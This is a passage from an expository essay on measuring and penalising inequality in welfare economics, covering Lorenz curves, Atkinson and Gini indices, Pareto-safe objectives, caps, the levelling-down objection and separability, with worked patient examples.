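The index depends on ε, but some comparisons give the same result whichever ε the planner chooses. To find them, economists use the Lorenz curve, a graph that the American statistician Max Lorenz proposed in 1905. It plots the share of the total that belongs to the worst-off 10 per cent, the worst-off 20 per cent, and so on. If everyone has the same outcome, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

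Under P, the worst-off third of the patients has 9.5 per cent of the years and the worst-off two-thirds has 38.1 per cent. Under Q, the figures are 21.1 and 52.6 per cent, so Q's curve is higher. The curves for R and S both lie on the diagonal.

Atkinson's theorem applies to two distributions with the same number of people and the same mean. The first distribution's Lorenz curve lies nowhere below the second's if and only if every concave sum ranks the first at least as high as the second.

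One half of the proof uses transfers. If the first curve lies nowhere below the second, a series of transfers from better-off to worse-off people can turn the second distribution into the first. No such transfer lowers a concave sum, and each one raises a strictly concave sum.

For the other half, suppose the first curve lies below the second at some point. Then for some number k, the k worst-off people have less in total under the first distribution than under the second. Count each person's outcome only up to a cap, z, equal to the kth-lowest outcome in the second distribution. This count is concave, since an extra year counts fully below the cap and not at all above it. Under the second distribution, the capped sum is the total of the k lowest outcomes, plus z for each of the other n − k people. Under the first, it is at most the total of the k lowest outcomes plus z for each of the others,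 which is smaller because the k lowest outcomes have a smaller total. So at least one concave sum ranks the second distribution higher.

An inequality index that satisfies the transfer principle falls with every transfer in the series, so it is lower for the distribution with the higher Lorenz curve. When the total is fixed and the curves do not cross, the distribution with the higher welfare sum therefore also has the lower index, for every strictly concave sum and every such index. The two approaches can conflict only when the total depends on how the planner divides things or when the Lorenz curves cross.

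This guarantee does not cover every statistic used to measure inequality. Schwartz and Winship imagine nine people with one dollar each and a tenth with a million. If the millionaire gives half the money to one of the others, the standard deviation of the logarithm of income rises from 1.8 to 2.28, even though the transfer narrows the gap between the two people. Dalton found a different fault in the average distance from the mean. It would not change if the government taxed people just above the mean and gave the money to millionaires, as long as nobody fell below the mean.

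### When the total depends on the division

If a planner can divide a fixed total of outcomes in any way, equal division maximizes every strictly concave sum and makes every index zero, so sums and indices lead to the same choice. But a fixed budget rarely means a fixed total of outcomes. The four options for three patients have different totals because a given treatment does more for some patients than for others. The options' Lorenz curves never cross, so all the conflict between sums and indices in this example comes from the differences in the total.

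Taxes affect the total too. In *Optimal Income Taxes, Transfers and Inequality for an Atkinson-Based Social Welfare Function*, Sattinger (2017) models an economy in which people adjust how much they work in response to taxes. Using an index of Atkinson's form, applied to people's utilities, Sattinger finds that the income tax that maximises welfare does not minimise inequality.

Economists can compare distributions with different means using a generalised Lorenz curve, which plots cumulative amounts instead of cumulative shares. Anthony Shorrocks showed in 1983 that if one distribution's generalised curve is higher throughout, every increasing and strictly concave sum ranks that distribution higher. For the three patients, this test ranks only the two pairs that the Pareto principle already ranks, because the generalised curves cross for every other pair.

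The test gives a clearer answer for household incomes in the United States. Cowell compares 1974 with 2004 and finds that, after adjusting for inflation, average income rose by 10 per cent for the poorest fifth of households and by 59 per cent for the richest fifth. The ordinary Lorenz curve was higher in 1974, so every index that depends only on shares and satisfies the transfer principle shows an increase in inequality. At ε = 1, the Atkinson index rose from 0.297 to 0.418. But the generalised curve was higher in 2004, so every increasing and strictly concave sum, averaged over households, ranks 2004 as better. The mean rose by 38 per cent, from $43,875 to $60,528, but by the identity, the EDE at ε = 1 rose by only 14 per cent, from about $30,800 to $35,200, because inequality increased. Someone who judged the two years by an inequality index alone would prefer 1974, even though every fifth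 of households had a lower average income then.

### When Lorenz curves cross

Suppose that a planner must choose between giving three patients (3, 9, 9) years and giving them (4, 5, 12). Both options total 21 years. The worst-off patient does better under the second, but the two worst-off patients together do better under the first, with 12 years against 9. The Lorenz curves therefore cross, and the choice depends on ε:

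- At ε = 1, the EDE is 6.24 years for (3, 9, 9) and 6.21 for (4, 5, 12), so the first option is slightly better.
- At ε = 2, the EDEs are 5.40 and 5.63, so the second is better.

The second option has the higher welfare sum when ε is above about 1.16, because the one year that the worst-off patient gains and the three that the best-off patient gains then count for more together than the four that the middle patient loses. The Atkinson index with the same ε always gives the same ranking as the sum here, because the mean is the same under both options. The Gini coefficient is 0.190 for the first option and 0.254 for the second, so a planner who minimises it will choose the first, while anyone whose ε is above 1.16 will prefer the second.

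Crossings normally occur when policies help or hurt the middle of a distribution. In *Why Measure Inequality?*, Kaplow (2002) considers a change that takes $2 from someone with the median income and gives $1 each to two others, one with 75 per cent of the median and one with twice the median. This raises welfare only if inequality aversion is above a critical value, which is about 1.9 with the power family.

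Lorenz curves also often cross when countries are compared. Schwartz and Winship used the economist Simon Kuznets's income data for twelve countries from around 1950, and found that the curves crossed in 50 of the 66 possible pairs. In one such pair, India and the United States, the poorest fifth received a larger share of all income in India (7.8 per cent against 4.8), but so did the richest twentieth (33.5 per cent against 20.4). The Atkinson index was higher for India at ε = 1 (0.295 against 0.243) and higher for the United States at ε = 2 (0.420 against 0.397). The two countries had the same index when ε was about 1.75.

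These reversals bear on an old dispute about whether measuring inequality requires a value judgement. Corrado Gini replied to Dalton in 1921 that Italian writers were trying to measure the inequality of incomes, not of welfare. *In defense of equality (without welfare economics)*, by Branko Milanovic, sides with Gini and compares measuring inequality to measuring temperature or height. Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018), in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, side with Atkinson and argue that no index is purely statistical, because different indices give more weight to the top, the middle or the bottom of the distribution.

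The twelve-country data support Atkinson's side. Two common measures of inequality, the coefficient of variation and the standard deviation of logarithms, disagreed about which country was more unequal in 28 of the 66 pairs, whereas two working thermometers would agree about which of two rooms is warmer. The Gini coefficient ranked the countries almost exactly as an Atkinson index with an ε between 0.55 and 0.95 did, while the standard deviation of logarithms gave the same ranking as an Atkinson index with an ε of just over 1.8. Someone who only wants to describe incomes can report several measures. But a planner who minimises one of them gives some people's outcomes more weight than others', and the Atkinson index at least makes the choice of weights explicit.

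### What an index value means

An Atkinson index of 0.25 means that the group could give up a quarter of its total without any loss of welfare if it shared the rest equally. How unequal the group is depends on ε. Creedy suggests picturing a very small group with the same index value. In a group of two with an index of 0.25, one person has 93 per cent of the total and the other has 7 per cent if ε is 0.5. The split is 83 to 17 if ε is 1, and 75 to 25 if ε is 2. An index value reported without its ε therefore conveys very little, and it is a mistake to compare indices calculated with different values of ε.

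The index also doesn't measure how much there is to share. Brandolini (2015), in *Gini vs. Dalton*, uses two cities from the novelist Italo Calvino, each with five equally large classes of inhabitants. In Anastasia the classes earn 50, 70, 80, 80 and 100 ducats, and in Zobeide each class earns one and a half times as much. At ε = 1 the index is 0.025 in both cities, but the EDE is 74 ducats in Anastasia and 111 in Zobeide. Some people would also deny that the cities are equally unequal, because the gap between the top and bottom classes is 50 ducats in Anastasia and 75 in Zobeide. An index based on absolute gaps, such as the Kolm–Pollak measure, would be higher for Zobeide.

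A lower index value is therefore not enough to show that a distribution is better. Kaplow points out that a country may have low inequality because it has helped its poor effectively or because it has destroyed the wealth of its upper classes in ways that also hurt the poor. The index could be the same in both cases.

Kaplow also doubts that anyone who wants to judge policies needs the index. Calculating it takes four steps: choose a welfare function, use it to calculate welfare, find the EDE, and compare the EDE with the mean. The planner can rank the options after the second step. The last two steps take the mean out of the result, and the planner has to put it back in before choosing. Kaplow accepts that inequality figures can correct for reports that give only average income, but thinks reporting welfare would do this better.

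This argument seems right for choosing between options. The EDE is in years or dollars, which addresses the likely complaint that welfare figures mean nothing to the public. The index is more useful for explaining a choice after the planner has made it. At ε = 1, for example, a hospital could say that it chose Q over P because cutting the loss due to inequality from 23 per cent to 5 per cent was worth a fall in the average from 7 years to 6.33.

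## When does minimising or penalising inequality leave everyone worse off?

Minimising inequality can leave everyone worse off when the most equal option has little to share out. Including the total or the average in the objective prevents this only if the penalty for inequality is weak enough. How weak it must be depends on the inequality measure, and a planner can find the limit by checking how the objective changes when only the best-off person gains.

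### Inequality as the only objective

Hall and colleagues use a two-person example to warn control engineers that minimising inequality can leave everyone worse off. One decision gives the two people costs of 1 and 2, and another gives them costs of 3 each, so both prefer the first. But the Gini coefficient is 1/6 for (1, 2) and zero for (3, 3), so a controller that minimises it chooses the second. The Jain index, the Hoover index and the coefficient of variation rank the two decisions the same way. Any measure that is at its best under perfect equality has this problem, because it gives equal outcomes the best score however badly off the people are.

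Minimising inequality can shrink total welfare by an arbitrarily large factor. *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh, 2018) studies the allocation of indivisible items. It defines the price of an inequality index as the highest total welfare of any Pareto-efficient allocation, divided by the lowest total among the allocations that minimise the index. It proves that this price is unbounded even with two people and two items. Suppose Ann values a lamp at 0.1 and a chair at 0.9, while Ben values the lamp at 1.9 and the chair at 0.1. If each gets the item they prefer, Ann ends up with 0.9 and Ben with 1.9. Minimising the Gini coefficient instead gives each the other item, because both then have exactly 0.1. Both are worse off, and the total falls from 2.8 to 0.2, a price of 14. Replacing 0.1, 0.9 and 1.9 with ε, 1 − ε and 2 − ε gives a price of (3 − 2ε)/(2ε), which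 is 149 when ε is 0.01 and grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

In another of their examples, three people rent three cars. One allocation gives everyone a car worth 8 to them, and another gives everyone a car worth 1. The Gini coefficient is zero for both, so Aleksandrov and colleagues suggest using welfare to choose among the allocations that minimise inequality. This selects the first allocation here, but it does not help Ann and Ben, because only one allocation minimises the coefficient in their case. The problem disappears if everyone values the items alike, because the total value is then the same for every allocation, and none can be better for one person without being worse for another.

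Minimising the coefficient also gives people a reason to lie about what they want. Suppose one person values two items at 1 and 2, and another values them at 3 and 1. The planner gives the first item to the first person and the second to the second, because each then gets an item they value at 1. If the first person instead claims to value the items at 0.5 and 3, the opposite allocation appears perfectly equal, so the planner chooses it. The two people then get items they actually value at 2 and 3, which leaves both better off than if the first person had told the truth.

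The same waste can occur with the one treatment discussed earlier, which would raise patient A's health score from 40 to 45 or patient B's from 60 to 67. If nobody gets the treatment, the Gini coefficient is 0.100. Treating A lowers it to 0.071, and treating B raises it to 0.126. A planner who minimises the coefficient treats A, as a prioritarian might. But if A is allergic to the drug, the planner throws it away instead of giving it to B. Cutting B's score from 60 to 50 and treating nobody would lower the coefficient further, to 0.056, so the planner would even prefer injuring B to treating A.

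### How strong can a penalty be?

Few people would defend those choices, and the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for inequality from the total or the average. We can test such an objective by giving the best-off person one more unit and everyone else nothing. This raises the total but also widens the gaps between that person and the others. If the score falls, the objective violates the strong Pareto principle. If the score also changes smoothly with people's outcomes, the objective violates the weak Pareto principle too, because the score would still fall if everyone else gained a small enough amount. The planner would then reject an option that is better for everybody.

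Consider first the total × (1 − λG), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Chen and Hooker show that, when λ is 1, this product equals the total minus the sum of the gaps between people divided by n. For other values of λ, it equals

total − (λ/n) × (sum of the gaps, counting each pair once)

An extra unit for the best-off person adds one to the total and widens n − 1 gaps by one unit each. The score therefore changes by 1 − λ(n − 1)/n, which is positive only if λ is less than n/(n − 1). When λ equals n/(n − 1), a gain to the best-off person leaves the score unchanged, so the objective satisfies the weak Pareto principle but not the strong one.

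The limit on λ is 1.5 for three people and about 1.01 for a hundred, so a λ of 1 is safe for a group of any size. If the coefficient leaves out self-pairs, the limit is exactly 1. With a λ of 2, which is above the limit, a group of three patients with 4 years each scores 12, while a group with 5, 5 and 20 years scores only 10, even though all three patients live longer.

A penalty based on the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is never safe if outcomes can be large enough. If someone at xᵢ gains a small amount, the mean minus λ times the variance changes in proportion to

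1 − 2λ(xᵢ − mean)

Extra life for anyone more than 1/(2λ) years above the mean lowers the score. A smaller λ raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. Under option P, the patients get 2, 6 and 13 years, so the third is six years above the mean, and extra life for that patient lowers the score if λ is above 1/12. If λ is 0.1, P scores 4.93 and an option with 2.1, 6.1 and 15 years scores 4.83, so the planner turns down extra life for all three patients.

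Multiplying the total by one minus the variance has the same fault, and *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) shows that the resulting ranking also depends on the units. Six people with outcomes of (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) score 6.03, while six people with 1 each score 6. If every outcome is multiplied by ten, the unequal group scores about −902 and the equal group scores 60. So if six people have 10 each and one of them rises to 20 while the others stay at 10, the score falls by more than 960.

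Replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, fixes the problem with units, but the largest safe penalty still depends on the size of the group. The best-off person can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which happens when everybody else has the same outcome. The mean minus λ standard deviations is therefore safe only if λ is below 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.71 for three people and 0.1 for 101. In a large population, one very fortunate person can make even a mild penalty unsafe.

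Subtracting a multiple of the Gini coefficient from the mean fails for a different reason. The coefficient measures gaps in proportion to the mean, so the same gap counts for more when people have little. With a multiple of 20, the score is 3.00 for option S, where three patients have three years each, and 2.82 for option Q, where they have 4, 6 and 9. S scores higher, though all three patients do better under Q. Giving one of the patients under S a fourth year lowers the score from 3 to 2, but if all three had 30 years, giving one of them an extra year would raise it. The objective therefore tends to go wrong where scarcity is most severe. For any multiple c and n patients, it is safe only while the mean stays above c(n − 1)/n, which is 13.3 years when c is 20 and n is 3.

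The weighted average from the first section, (1 − λ) × total + λ × (1 − G), has the same fault. With three patients and λ at about 0.984, it ranks options the same way as the mean minus 20G.

By contrast, the mean × (1 − Atkinson index) equals the EDE, which rises whenever anyone gains, provided all outcomes are positive. A planner who wants a larger discount for inequality should raise ε rather than double the discount, because doubling it can lower the score when someone gains and no one loses. With ε = 1 and twice the discount, option Q scores 5.67, but it would score 4.59 if the third patient had 30 years instead of nine.

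| Objective | When it satisfies the strong Pareto principle |
|---|---|
| An inequality measure alone | Not in general |
| Total × (1 − λG) | λ below n/(n − 1) |
| Mean − λ × standard deviation | λ below 1/√(n − 1) |
| Mean − λ × variance | While nobody is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean |
| Mean − cG | While the mean is above c(n − 1)/n |
| Mean × (1 − Atkinson index) | Always, if outcomes are positive |

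### Weighting people by rank

The mean × (1 − G) equals the average of the lower of two outcomes when two people are picked at random and the same person can be picked twice. Under option Q, this average is 5.22 years. The objective respects the Pareto principle because, if somebody gains and nobody loses, the lower outcome never falls in any pair, and it rises when the person who gains is picked twice.

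The worst-off person has the lower outcome in more pairs than anyone else, so that person's outcome gets the most weight. With n people, the weights are the odd numbers from 2n − 1 down to 1, divided by n², which gives 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three patients. *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) places this objective in a class of welfare functions that weight people by rank and reflect relative deprivation. The objective also equals twice the area under the generalised Lorenz curve.

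The generalised Gini family allows other weights. The planner sorts the outcomes from lowest to highest, multiplies each by the weight for its position, and adds up the results. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) use the family to train software that must serve several users at once, and trace it to the economist John Weymark's work in 1981. They require the weights to be positive and to fall with each step up the ranking. Positive weights make the objective satisfy the Pareto principle, because when somebody gains and nobody loses, no value in the sorted list falls and at least one rises. Falling weights make it satisfy the transfer principle, because a unit counts for more in a lower position.

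This gives another way to understand the limit on λ. The total × (1 − λG) gives the person in position k, counting up from the worst-off, a weight of

1 − λ(2k − n − 1)/n

For any positive λ, the weights fall from the worst-off person to the best-off. They are all positive, and the objective belongs to the family, exactly when λ is below n/(n − 1). With three people and a λ of 2, the weights are 7/3, 1 and −1/3, so giving the best-off person more years lowers the objective's value.

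Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, set two requirements for a fairness measure, and an inequality index fails both. The measure must never fall when some people gain and nobody loses. It must also equal c when everyone has c, so its value is in the same units as people's rewards. They apply generalised Gini functions, which meet both requirements, to problems that include setting prices and relocating taxis in a model based on New York trip records.

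A planner still has to choose the weights. The economists Nanak Kakwani, David Donaldson and John Weymark made this choice easier by developing versions of the Gini that set the weights with a single parameter. One version picks m people at random instead of two, and averages the lowest outcome among them over all possible picks. The result is the mean when m is one and the mean × (1 − G) when m is two, and it approaches the worst-off person's outcome as m grows. For the three patients, P is best with one pick and Q with two. With three picks, R is best, at 5 years against 4.70 for Q and 3.44 for P.

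Some other ways of setting the weights satisfy the Pareto principle but can change the ranking when the size of the group changes. Suppose each person counts half as much as the person just below them, so the weights for three patients are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Q then scores 9.25 and R scores 8.75. If the ward instead has two patients of each kind, the weights continue to 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Q now scores 9.09 and R scores 9.84, so the planner switches to R although neither distribution has changed in a way that seems to matter. Wei proves that this scheme always agrees with leximin once the population is copied enough times, and concludes that it is unsuitable. The objection doesn't apply to the mean × (1 − G), because its weights depend on the share of people below someone, not the number.

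Wei also criticises a scheme that discounts each distinct level of well-being instead of each person. If the population is large enough, the scheme ranks one spread evenly between 9 and 10 below one split between levels 1 and 10. It can also violate the weak Pareto principle in a small group. If each new level counts half as much as the one below, three people with 9 each score 27, but outcomes of (9.1, 9.1, 10) score only 23.2. The score falls even though everyone gains, because the person with 10 is now on a second level and that outcome is halved.

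### The Hooker–Williams rule

Weights based on rank are awkward to choose because a weight of 5/9 has no obvious meaning for a patient. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, propose a rule whose only parameter is a gap, Δ, in the same units as the outcomes. The planner tries to help the worse-off of two people when their outcomes differ by less than Δ, and maximises the plain sum when they differ by more. They argue that a fair-minded planner should favour the worse-off, but not when everyone else would lose too much.

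For n people, the score is

(n − 1)Δ + sum of the larger of m and xᵢ − Δ

where m is the lowest outcome and the sum runs over everyone. Anyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as if they had the same outcome as that person. Anyone further ahead counts for their own outcome, less Δ. The term (n − 1)Δ prevents the score from jumping when the rule switches. With a Δ of zero the rule is the utilitarian sum, and with a large enough Δ it is maximin.

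In the one-treatment example, the rule gives the treatment to B if Δ is below 17 points of health and to A if Δ is above 17. The scores for the four options are as follows.

| Δ, in years | P (2, 6, 13) | Q (4, 6, 9) | R (5, 5, 5) | S (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 21 | 19 | 19 | 13 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 | 23 | 17 |
| 11 | 28 | 34 | 37 | 31 |

Under this rule, P is best until Δ reaches 3, and R is best after that. The compromise, Q, is never best, although it is best under both the sum of logarithms and the food-bank objective. A planner who wants something between the largest total and the best outcome for the worst-off may not get it from this rule.

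The method's main attraction is that people can discuss Δ without knowing any mathematics. Hooker and Williams suggest working out what several values would mean in typical cases and asking the people affected which allocations they prefer. The planner can then apply the chosen value to every budget without reopening the argument. The computing is also manageable, since standard software solved their version of a health-planning problem in a few seconds, even with a thousand groups of patients.

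The rule never ranks an option above one that is better for everyone, because every term in the sum rises when everyone gains. But the score may not rise when only some people gain. If Δ is 27 or more in the one-treatment example, giving B the treatment and throwing it away have the same score, since the rule counts B as having A's health either way. So the rule satisfies the weak Pareto principle but not the strong one.

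Chen and Hooker point out that the score also violates the transfer principle when there are three or more people. Suppose Δ is 5 and the planner moves a year from the third patient under P to the second, changing (2, 6, 13) to (2, 7, 12). The score falls from 22 to 21 because the third patient's loss counts in full, while the second patient's gain doesn't count because that patient is still within five years of the first. Transfers of this kind led Chateauneuf and Moyes to question the principle. Chen and Hooker prove that the score never falls if the planner takes equal amounts from everyone above some position in the ranking and gives equal amounts to everyone below another, lower position.

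They also offer a way to make everyone's gains count. The planner first maximises the Hooker–Williams score to determine the lowest outcome. Keeping that outcome fixed, the planner then maximises a second function, which gives extra weight to the next-lowest outcome, and continues up the ranking until the next person is more than Δ ahead of the worst-off. If only patient B can use the treatment, this procedure gives it to B.

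A more serious difficulty is that the worst-off person's outcome counts once for each person within Δ of it, so someone more than Δ behind everybody else counts only once, as in the plain sum. When Δ is 3, the first patient under P gets no priority, because the next patient is four years ahead. If the second patient had four years instead of six, the first patient's outcome would count twice. Hooker and Williams want to limit how much others must give up for the worst-off, but the gap between people is a poor guide to that, because helping someone far behind may require little sacrifice from others.

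### Caps on inequality

Instead of penalising inequality, a planner can cap it and choose the option with the largest total among those that remain. A cap of 0.2 on the Gini coefficient rules out P, so the planner chooses Q. A cap of 0.1 also rules out Q, so the planner chooses R. If R is unavailable, S is the only option left under a cap of 0.1, and the planner gives each patient three years even though another option would give every patient more.

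Cousins links caps and penalties using Lagrangian duality, a standard result in optimisation. Under suitable conditions, the best option under a cap is also the best option for a planner who subtracts a certain multiple of the index from the mean. The multiple is the rate at which the mean would rise if the planner relaxed the cap slightly. Among the four options, a planner who maximises the mean minus cG chooses P if c is below 3.8, Q if c is between 3.8 and 7.6, and R if c is higher. Without R, the planner stays with Q until c reaches 19 and then switches to S. So the objective that ranked S above Q, the mean minus 20G, has the same effect here as a cap of 0.1.

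The conditions often fail when there are only a few options. Suppose the planner could also choose (4.5, 5.5, 6.5), which has a mean of 5.5 and a Gini coefficient of 0.081. This is the best option if the coefficient is capped at 0.1. But no penalty of c times the coefficient makes it the best option, because it beats Q only if c is above 8.8 and beats R only if c is below 6.2.

Even where a cap and a penalty lead to the same choice, they commit the planner to different things. A cap limits inequality however much the planner must give up to meet it, which may be very little in one hospital and years of life in another. A fixed penalty sets how much the planner will give up for a given reduction in inequality, so the level of inequality can vary. If the objective is the mean × (1 − Atkinson index) or a member of the generalised Gini family, the planner will also never choose an option that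 is worse for everyone than another available option. A cap doesn't guarantee this, so anyone who uses one, perhaps because the law requires it, should check whether it rules out an option that would be better for everybody.

This problem has come up in machine learning, where many methods cap the difference between groups in how often a system makes mistakes or favourable decisions. Cousins cites work by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, and by Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe, which found that tightening these caps can reduce welfare, even for the disadvantaged group. The caps apply to groups and decisions rather than to a Gini coefficient of well-being, but they fail for the same reason, which is that capping a difference does not require making anyone better off.

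### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like these to object to the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. If that view is right, a disaster that made the better-off as badly off as everyone else would be good in one way, even if it helped nobody. Blinding everyone who can see would also be in one way an improvement, because it would remove an inequality between them and the blind. Parfit and many others found this very hard to believe.

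*Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), a paper on spreading information through social networks, treats the levelling-down objection as another name for the Pareto principle. Parfit's objection is stronger than that principle, which implies only that blinding the sighted to make everyone equal would be worse overall. Parfit also denies that it would be better in any way.

Larry Temkin, an egalitarian philosopher, accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but denies that it is better overall, since equality is not all that matters. Many people find the first claim absurd because they assume that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Temkin rejects that assumption. If the wicked flourish while saints suffer, the situation seems bad in a way that goes beyond its being bad for the saints. Making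 the wicked less happy could then be an improvement in one respect, though it would benefit nobody.

The safe objectives described above fit Temkin's position well. As Wei describes it, one of Temkin's measures of inequality gives each person a complaint against everyone who is better off. If each complaint equals the gap in years between the two people, then under option Q the first patient has complaints of 2 and 5 and the second has one of 3, for a total of 10. Nobody has a complaint under S, so S is better in that respect. But the total × (1 − G) subtracts only a third of the summed complaints from the 19 years under Q, which leaves 15.7, well above the 9 years under S.

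Under this reply, the egalitarian must say how much equality matters, and the Pareto principle limits how much it can matter. With a λ of 4, Q would score 5.7 and S would be better overall. Judging each case by intuition is not a reliable alternative. Wei imagines someone who prefers (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total. Each preference sounds reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so using any single scoring rule would mean giving one of them up. The product, for example, ranks (5, 9) first and (6, 6) last.

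Critics can still ask why equality should always be sacrificed when nobody gains from it. If the objective is total × (1 − G), a vast gain to the best-off person is an improvement however far it leaves everyone else behind. An egalitarian who thinks that inequality is bad in itself might expect it to outweigh the gain at some point. That position is consistent, but it rejects the strong Pareto principle, so a planner who holds it has to be willing to withhold a benefit that would harm nobody.

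Prioritarians avoid the levelling-down objection because their sums contain no term for the gaps between people. Making someone worse off lowers that person's contribution and raises nobody else's, so levelling down is not better in any respect. Yet by the Atkinson identity, a sum from the power family ranks options exactly as the mean × (1 − Atkinson index) does. A prioritarian and an egalitarian could therefore use the same objective and agree about every allocation among a fixed group of people while disagreeing about whether S is better than Q in any respect. The objection may help to decide which of them has the better reasons, but it gives a planner a reason to change the objective only if the objective sometimes ranks an option like S above one like Q.

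Other defenders of equality point out that inequality often harms people. It can damage the self-respect of those at the bottom, let the rich dominate politics, or make neighbours trust each other less. In such cases, reducing inequality benefits somebody, so it is not levelling down. Suppose the first patient under Q feels so humiliated by the other patients' better prospects that the four years are worth only 2.5 years of ordinary life. S, which gives each patient three years, is then better for that patient, so the Pareto principle no longer ranks Q above S.

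This reply depends on the facts, and it is more convincing for incomes in a country than for strangers on a hospital's waiting list who will never learn how the others fared. Humiliation is a loss of well-being, so the planner should include it in the first patient's outcome, which changes Q to (2.5, 6, 9). The utilitarian sum and the sum of logarithms still favour Q over S, while maximin now favours S. A planner who then adds a penalty for inequality needs a further reason for it, such as priority for the worse-off or the belief that inequality is bad in itself, because otherwise the same humiliation is counted twice.

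## Should the comparison of two options depend on people they do not affect?

Some objectives penalise inequality and still respect the Pareto principle. Unlike a sum, they can let the outcome of someone who fares the same under both options determine which option is better. With three or more people, the additive representation theorem implies that any ranking that is continuous and satisfies the strong Pareto principle, but cannot be represented by a sum, must sometimes do this. Economists call a ranking separable if it never does.

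An example with three patients shows that the mean × (1 − Gini coefficient) is not separable. Two of the patients will get either 4 and 8 more years of healthy life, or 5 and 6. The third gets the same number of years under both options.

| Third patient's years | Score if the others get (4, 8) | Score if the others get (5, 6) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25/9 | 26/9 | (5, 6) |
| 20 | 64/9 | 63/9 | (4, 8) |

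The choice changes because this objective weights people by rank. When the third patient has one year, the first patient ranks in the middle and the second at the top, so a year for the first counts three times as much as a year for the second. Moving from (4, 8) to (5, 6) gives the first patient one year and takes two from the second, so it is worthwhile. When the third patient has 20 years, the first patient ranks at the bottom and the second in the middle. A year for the first then counts only five-thirds as much as a year for the second, which is too little to justify the move. The choice switches when the third patient has 7.5 years.

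The sum of logarithms favours (4, 8) in both rows, because 4 × 8 is more than 5 × 6 and multiplying both products by the third patient's years doesn't change their order. A more inequality-averse sum, such as the power family with ε = 2, favours (5, 6) in both rows. No sum that applies the same function to each patient's years favours a different option in each row.

### Equality and priority

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has argued that it matters little whether a planner values equality or gives priority to the worse-off, because a prioritarian sum can be rewritten as a mean discounted for inequality, as in the Atkinson identity. If the two kinds of planner always make the same choices, a hospital has little reason to prefer one to the other.

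John Broome replies that separability marks a real difference between the two views. For an egalitarian, but not for a prioritarian, the value of one person's outcome depends on how others fare. An egalitarian can therefore prefer (5, 6) in the first row of the table and (4, 8) in the second, which a prioritarian cannot do. Broome also argues that an egalitarian must rank some pairs of options in an order that a prioritarian cannot.

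A coin toss can produce such a pair. Under a joint gamble, two patients both get 8 years if the coin lands heads and both get 4 if it lands tails. Under a split gamble, the first gets 8 and the second 4 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each patient has an even chance of 4 or 8 years under both gambles, so the expected total is 12 years either way. An egalitarian prefers the joint gamble, because only the split gamble leaves one patient worse off than the other. The prioritarian sum under the split gamble is g(8) + g(4), however the coin lands. Under the joint gamble it is 2g(8) on heads and 2g(4) on tails, which also averages to g(8) + g(4). A prioritarian who averages the sum over the coin toss must therefore be indifferent between the gambles, whatever function g is.

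The example also limits Fleurbaey's argument to cases where the planner knows what each option will bring. In those cases, the sum of logarithms and its EDE rank the options in the same order. But a planner who averages the EDE over the coin toss gets 6 years for the joint gamble and 5.66 for the split one, and so prefers the joint gamble, as the egalitarian does.

Broome doubts whether prioritarianism is intelligible, which also bears on this dispute. If there is no independent measure of well-being, a prioritarian sum is just a plain sum on another scale.

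Rescaling each person's well-being cannot turn the mean × (1 − Gini coefficient) into a plain sum. A plain sum of rescaled well-being ranks the first two patients' options in the same order whatever the third patient has, whereas the Gini-based ranking can change with the third patient's well-being. So if Broome's doubt is justified, prioritarians are utilitarians with an unusual measure of well-being, and only people whose rankings are not separable hold a distinct view about distribution.

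### Deciding for part of a population

Separability has practical advantages whichever philosopher is right. A planner who uses the mean × (1 − Gini coefficient), unlike one who uses a sum, has to know how everyone else is doing before choosing between two patients. The planner also has to decide whether "everyone else" means, for example, the ward, the hospital or the country. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, include past generations, non-human animals and even faraway aliens among those a choice might not affect. They also suggest that someone with a non-separable ranking may be open to a new form of manipulation. In the example, anyone who can change the planner's beliefs about the third patient can change what the first two receive.

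Reports on regions raise a similar problem. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, describes a hypothetical analyst who finds that poverty has fallen in both of a country's two regions but risen in the country as a whole. The choice of poverty measure may be the only cause of this contradiction. A requirement called subgroup consistency rules it out. For a welfare measure, it means that if welfare rises in one region and falls in none, and the regions' populations stay the same size, national welfare must rise.

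The objective mean × (1 − Gini coefficient) fails this test. Suppose two people in the north go from (4, 8) to (5, 6), while two people in the south go from 20 each to 20.5 each. The score rises in both regions, from 5 to 5.25 in the north and from 20 to 20.5 in the south, but the national score falls from 9.25 to 9.19. This cannot happen with a sum, because the national total is the sum of the regional totals.

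The Gini coefficient has the same fault when planners use it to measure inequality alone. Suppose three people in the east have 6, 12 and 24, and three in the west have 16 each. If the east changes to 8, 9 and 25, its total is still 42 and its Gini coefficient falls from 0.286 to 0.270. Nothing changes in the west, yet the national coefficient rises from 0.189 to 0.196 because the gaps between easterners and westerners widen on average. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 falls both in the east, from 0.143 to 0.131, and in the country, from 0.076 to 0.070.

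Some analysts also want to split national inequality into a part within regions and a part between them. According to the World Bank handbook, only the generalised entropy family of indices allows the usual form of this split. The Atkinson index is subgroup consistent but does not belong to this family. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) shows graphically that indices fail in different ways and at different points of the income distribution.

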